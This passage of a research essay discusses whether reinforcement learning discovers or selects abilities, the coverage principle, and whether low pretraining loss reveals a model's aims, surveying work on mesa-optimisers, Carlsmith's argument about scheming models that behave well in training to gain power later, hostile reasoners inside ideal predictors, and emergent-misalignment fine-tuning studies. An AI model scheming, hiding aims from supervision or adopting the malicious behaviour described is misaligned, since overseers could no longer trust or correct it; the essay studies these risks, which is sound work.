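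Their own method adds a little distillation where reinforcement learning has no correct attempts to reinforce. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that had taken slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and ten that remained unsolved. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Averaged over five starting models, ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8.

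The first figure is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The second shows that a small amount of outside help can make many more problems solvable, but not that reinforcement learning can discover the missing methods by itself. Several of the starting models had also already been post-trained, so the gain is not measured from models trained only on next-token prediction.

All these studies share a weakness, which is that a model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Training that seems to make a problem solvable may therefore only make the model solve it more often.

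### The coverage principle

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that has a reasonable chance of producing a good answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this coverage and shows that the pretraining loss can be a poor measure of it.

Suppose each problem has exactly one correct solution. Model A gives every correct solution a probability of 1/16. Model B gives 90% of them a probability of almost 1 and the other 10% a probability of about one in a billion.

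| Model | Average loss per solution (bits) | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6% | 98% |
| B | 3 | 90% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better when given one attempt per problem. But reinforcement learning could improve Model A on every problem, while Model B would almost never produce a right answer to the problems it still fails.

To define coverage in general, let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability of response *y* to prompt *x* in the data, and π̂(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model gives it. Chen, Huang and colleagues measure how often the model's probability is too low by a factor of at least *N*:

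$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low value on the coverage measure, where lower is better, is both necessary and sufficient for success when a model writes about *N* answers and a checker picks the best. They expect reinforcement learning to need some form of coverage too, though researchers understand its requirements less well.

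The loss does provide a guarantee:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

Here the KL divergence is the total for a whole response, in nats, so it usually grows with length. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token has a total of 10 nats on a 1,000-token response. To guarantee a value of at most 10%, *N* would have to exceed 10⁴³.

Real coverage can be far better than this guarantee. For example, if a coin lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses, a model that gives heads a probability of zero has infinite population loss but fails to cover only one toss in 1,000. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to produce good coverage even when the excess loss is large, and that long responses need not make coverage worse. In their experiments on a graph problem, excess loss grew in proportion to answer length while coverage stayed about the same.

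In the same experiments, coverage sometimes got worse as training continued, even though the loss kept falling. For large *N*, coverage predicted success better than the loss did. A developer who saves several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest loss may therefore choose a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

The theory assumes that the training data contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability. A base model might still produce a solution to an unsolved mathematical problem by combining familiar steps, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

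### What the pretraining loss tracks

OpenAI has published some evidence about its leading models in Pachocki's post, which gives their log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss) on code they had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, notes that OpenAI did not name the last model.

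In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly again. The breakthroughs in mathematics came after both the progress in post-training and reasoning and the renewed fall in loss, so we cannot tell from their timing which was responsible. Changes of tokenizer and the small amount of test data also make the loss values harder to compare.

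In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov separates the two kinds of progress statistically, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models whose base models have the same loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improve by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss is 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text.

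This estimate describes the speed of progress, so it doesn't mean that 52% of a model's ability comes from post-training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because release date stands in for everything else that improved over time, including distillation and longer reasoning before each answer. Base models with the same loss may also differ in useful ways, as the coverage results show.

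The ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning seems to depend especially closely on pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability closely tracked the base model's loss, improving as the loss fell. Some changes of architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with loss.

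This suggests that pretraining mainly improves what a model can work out internally before it writes the next token, while reinforcement learning mainly improves how it uses many tokens to reach an answer. The next-token prediction loss mostly doesn't measure the second improvement. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly helps models solve problems but does not lower their perplexity.

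### Selection or discovery?

This evidence could mean that reinforcement learning selects from abilities the model already gained from prediction, or that it creates new ones through search and feedback. For small models after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the evidence favours selection. Two groups found little or no improvement in what the models could solve when given many attempts, and a method that involves no training achieved most of the improvement that reinforcement learning gives on a single attempt.

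Reinforcement learning on language needs a starting point that already produces some right answers, and next-token prediction provides it. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Supporters of discovery can cite Go, where, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, reinforcement learning has produced programs that found new strategies and surpassed human players, including one that learned without any human games. But Go is unusually easy to start learning from nothing, because even random moves lead to a finished game with a winner, which gives the program useful feedback from the beginning.

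OpenAI reported that the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. This does not settle the question either, because OpenAI measured pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, which should rise under both readings.

Repeatedly selecting things that a base model can already do can also produce solutions that it would almost never find by sampling. Suppose a solution requires four unfamiliar moves, and the base model makes each one correctly 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts, so training on this problem alone would give it almost no feedback. If the training set also contains easier problems that need only one of these moves, the model will sometimes solve them, and reinforcement learning can raise the chance of each move to 90%. The model will then solve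 the original problem 66% of the time. This could explain why longer training on well-chosen problems sometimes extends a model's abilities further than the short runs that Yue and colleagues studied.

An experiment could distinguish the two readings by measuring how likely the base model was to find the solutions that its trained version finds. The base model's training text should exclude the output of models that have been through reinforcement learning, since such text could pass on what they learned. Excluding it is becoming hard. Even the AliceAI base model went through a "reasoning stage", and OpenAI's training data for GPT-6 Astra included text by earlier models. The test problems should have solutions that a program can check and nobody can guess, such as formal proofs, and the trained model should receive no solutions from a teacher.

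Ordinary sampling cannot measure a chance as small as one in a trillion, but the trained model's answers can help. For every answer *y* that it writes, a program can calculate the probability that each version gives to *y*, and then average their ratio over the correct answers:

$$P_{\text{base}}(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{trained}}\left[\mathbf{1}(y\text{ is correct})\,\frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)}{P_{\text{trained}}(y)}\right].$$

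The bracket counts wrong answers as zero. The formula omits any solutions that the trained model can no longer produce. It also needs many samples, because a few rare answers with large ratios may dominate the average. A result of one in 1,000 would favour selection, because a patient user could have got the same solution by repeatedly sampling the base model. A result of one in a trillion would mean that training had made a practically unreachable solution available.

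The experimenters should also spend as much computation on better sampling from the base model as reinforcement learning used, to see whether the base model can solve the same problems. A second training run without the easier problems would show whether the model had built up its new ability in stages. For the systems behind the October results, only OpenAI has the two versions that this comparison requires.

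## Does a low loss reveal what a model is trying to do?

A base model's loss measures only how accurately it predicts text. Models with quite different aims, or with no aims, could make the same predictions, so a very low loss doesn't show that a model is trying to predict text.

### Selection and pursuit

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose that shaped a system from any goal the system pursues. In their simplest example, a designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through parameter settings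 for a low loss, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

If the network is an optimiser, its internal objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the second program will skilfully pursue the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, even though humans mostly want other things and some decide not to have children.

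Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies this distinction to reinforcement learning. Reward changes the network, making it more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up rubbish, but does not automatically create a desire for someone to press the button. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but points out that it selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies high reward, such as a clean floor. Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to loss.

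Turner later limited the essay's claim to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without a learned model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program does pursue reward if its programmers built it to plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. A pretrained language model has no built-in search for low loss.

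Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about prediction. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting sensory signals, yet a person adding two numbers is doing arithmetic, not trying to predict anything. Alexander's AI example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks in text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's expected length by an operation like rotating the curve. Training on prediction produced a mechanism that counts and compares. The example shows that a predictor need not contain anything like a wish to predict, though some other part of the model could still represent an aim.

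Pretraining loss does little to distinguish models with different aims. Suppose two models make identical forecasts on a fixed collection of text. One only computes forecasts, while the other aims to keep its future losses low and would make the world's text more repetitive if it could. Under teacher forcing, a forecast never changes the tokens that follow it, so the second model can't act on its aim, and both have the same loss.

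### Carlsmith's counting argument

If many aims fit the same training behaviour, a model might seem likely to have an unwanted one simply because there are so many unwanted aims. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument for an especially worrying kind of model, the schemer, which performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. Carlsmith assumes that the model makes plans in pursuit of goals. To scheme, it must also understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it.

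Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To score highly, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or human happiness, since each gives it the same reason to collect coins for now. Many more goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than without it. According to the strict counting argument, this means that training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

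Carlsmith gives this version less weight than what he calls the hazy counting argument, because training might favour one type of model regardless of how many goals each type allows. In his analogy, a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may still have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it. The hazy argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

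The argument also assumes that scheming would be a good strategy, which Carlsmith considers uncertain. Training keeps changing a model after it begins to scheme, so its goals may not survive. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them better at stacking. By the end, they may care more about bricks than about the charity.

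### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, because a network that generalises must answer new questions correctly, while one that has only memorised its training data can answer them in any way.

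Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these rules gets even half of the other problems right, yet the network generalised to new problems. An inability to represent bad rules doesn't explain this, because Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training images but did no better than chance on other images.

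Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any. They also doubt that a trained network will have a separate component that holds its goal. Even if it did, the goal might describe the network's behaviour poorly. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to suggest plans for an operation and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough suggestions, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the second program, such as cleaning the operating room endlessly and never operating. It would not devise clever schemes to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1%.

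### What should be counted?

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger objected that the parody counts rules, meaning complete lists of questions and answers, when it should count the ways of implementing each rule. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and a program of exactly 100 bits has to fit them. If describing the line takes 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, which allows 2⁷⁰ programs. If memorising the points takes 70 bits, only 2³⁰ programs do so. Programs that describe the line then outnumber those that memorise the points by about a trillion to one, even though the memorising programs can give many different answers on other inputs.

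The tiny network in the earlier section on inductive bias shows the same effect. Counting each rule once makes OR and XOR equally likely, whereas counting parameter settings strongly favours OR. A count can therefore predict generalisation, so the failure of the parody does not refute every counting argument.

Another commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that a count of this kind still favours unwanted goals. A program whose goal is set by whatever random bits come next has a shorter description than one that specifies helpfulness, and if the program is already capable of scheming, nearly any goal will lead it to give the right answers in training. Someone else asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weight of each goal. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its probability of heads is wrong, but a guess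 of about 0.6 is good. The reply was that every count needs weights, and that under any reasonable weights for neural networks, most of the goals that fit the training data would still be unwanted.

Nobody has derived those weights for a large network. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is random, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord was drawn. In a comment, the post's author adds that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

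Success on new data shows that training does not choose among rules at random. It counts against memorisers, which fail on held-out problems, but not in the same way against schemers, which would pass because they have the same reason to do well on any problem that resembles training. To rule out schemers, one would have to show that whatever favours generalisation also works against hidden aims.

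Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also argue that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely on subtle evidence that it has escaped supervision. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how strong the bias against scheming would be in a model that can already plan. Schemers do have the advantage that their goals can be simpler, but Carlsmith thinks it may be very small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a millionth of its capacity. A capable model needs these concepts to understand the world anyway, so using one as a goal might take almost no extra capacity.

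Evidence from simpler systems is mixed. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which one commenter cited, a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the program went right and ignored it. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although many stranger rules would also have fitted those games. The inductive bias favoured the intended goal once the data distinguished it from the obvious alternative, but the developers had to know which alternative to rule out.

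The argument is weaker for a model that has only been pretrained. Carlsmith's count starts with models that pursue goals, and a base model may not pursue any. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* worries about deceptive models but thought pretraining alone was unlikely, though not impossible, to produce them, and was more concerned about later training.

### Hostile reasoners inside an ideal predictor

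In 2016 Paul Christiano suggested that hidden aims might influence even a perfect predictor. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions until a crucial moment, then a false one that serves their purposes.

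Such a program could be shorter than the true explanation of the data. The true program has to specify the laws of our universe and where the data come from, such as a particular camera. The hostile program needs to specify only simple laws and an output channel, because its inhabitants can work out the rest while it runs. Solomonoff induction does not penalise running time.

Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and the hostile program is 990. The hostile program then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. As long as both fit the data, it has 99.9% of the weight in the forecast, so the forecast will match its false prediction. If the hostile program were 1,010 bits long instead, the true program would have 99.9% of the weight and the attack would fail. The argument therefore depends on which program is shorter, and nobody can calculate this.

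Solomonoff's guarantee still limits the total damage from wrong predictions. But the hostile reasoners would choose the moments when a wrong prediction mattered most.

The main reply is that this has little to do with real networks. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing power, while a language model has a fixed number of steps for each token and cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves. Carlsmith calls the relevance to current networks extremely unclear, and Belrose and Pope argue that neural networks look nothing like the ideal predictor. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced systems trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Limited computing power is a good objection to the simulated universes, but it does not rule out a reasoner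 that needs less computation, which a network might learn because reasoning helps it predict. Whether training produces a reasoner with its own aims depends again on inductive bias.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence about which explanation a model will adopt for its training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

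The rate depended heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for producing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. Another control kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

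A Bayesian mixture predictor would behave similarly. Someone who hides flaws in code from a person asking for help is more likely than most people to be malicious, so such examples shift its weight towards malicious writers. A teacher who supplies flawed code for a security course gives no such evidence.

The effect extends beyond misconduct. In later work on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

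Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of their two runs.

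The misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, the models that became misaligned had already made 93% of their improvement at writing insecure code by the last saved version that was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Two versions of a model can therefore be almost equally good at the task they were trained on and behave very differently on other tasks.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

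The insecure-code examples fit at least two descriptions of the model. The narrow description is that it writes bad code but is otherwise helpful, and the broad one is that it is harmful in general. If the examples are equally probable under both descriptions, no number of examples can change how likely one is relative to the other. For example, if the broad description starts out four times as likely as the narrow one, it is still four times as likely after 6,000 examples, although both have become more likely relative to the description of a model that is always helpful. The model's behaviour on unrelated questions can then tell us something about its inductive bias.

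Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad solution instead of the narrow one. They were able to train a narrowly harmful model by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects, which shows that the narrow solution exists. But the broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for the same amount of change to the model, and more stable, because small disturbances raised its loss less. An optimiser that starts from the original model and takes small steps should therefore reach the broad solution more easily.

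Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution without such a penalty. In most cases, broad misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using 29 schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This result fits Soligo and colleagues' account, but it comes from only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to training.

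Researchers disagree about what the broad solution consists of. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a few directions in the model's activations that represent types of character and exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

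Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model adopts an evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because it compares averages over groups of questions at the layer where the relationship was strongest.

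Format mattered too. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. In one case, removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every narrow dataset switches on the same aim. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things. According to the paper, it is still unclear why the effect spreads so widely, because each explanation rests on different models and data.

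The change in behaviour may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of a misaligned model's apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behaviour. A model whose behaviour changes this easily may not have a stable aim.

These experiments measure the inductive bias of a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens of text, including text about villains, criminals and hostile machines. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses good and bad code by many kinds of writer, so it does not consistently reward one kind of conduct. The results therefore show how a pretrained model generalises from narrow training, but not whether pretraining itself gives a model aims. What a model learns in pretraining can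 still matter later. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions correlated weakly with those of the original pretrained model, at about 0.3 on average. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that what models learned about alignment in pretraining still influenced their behaviour after later training.
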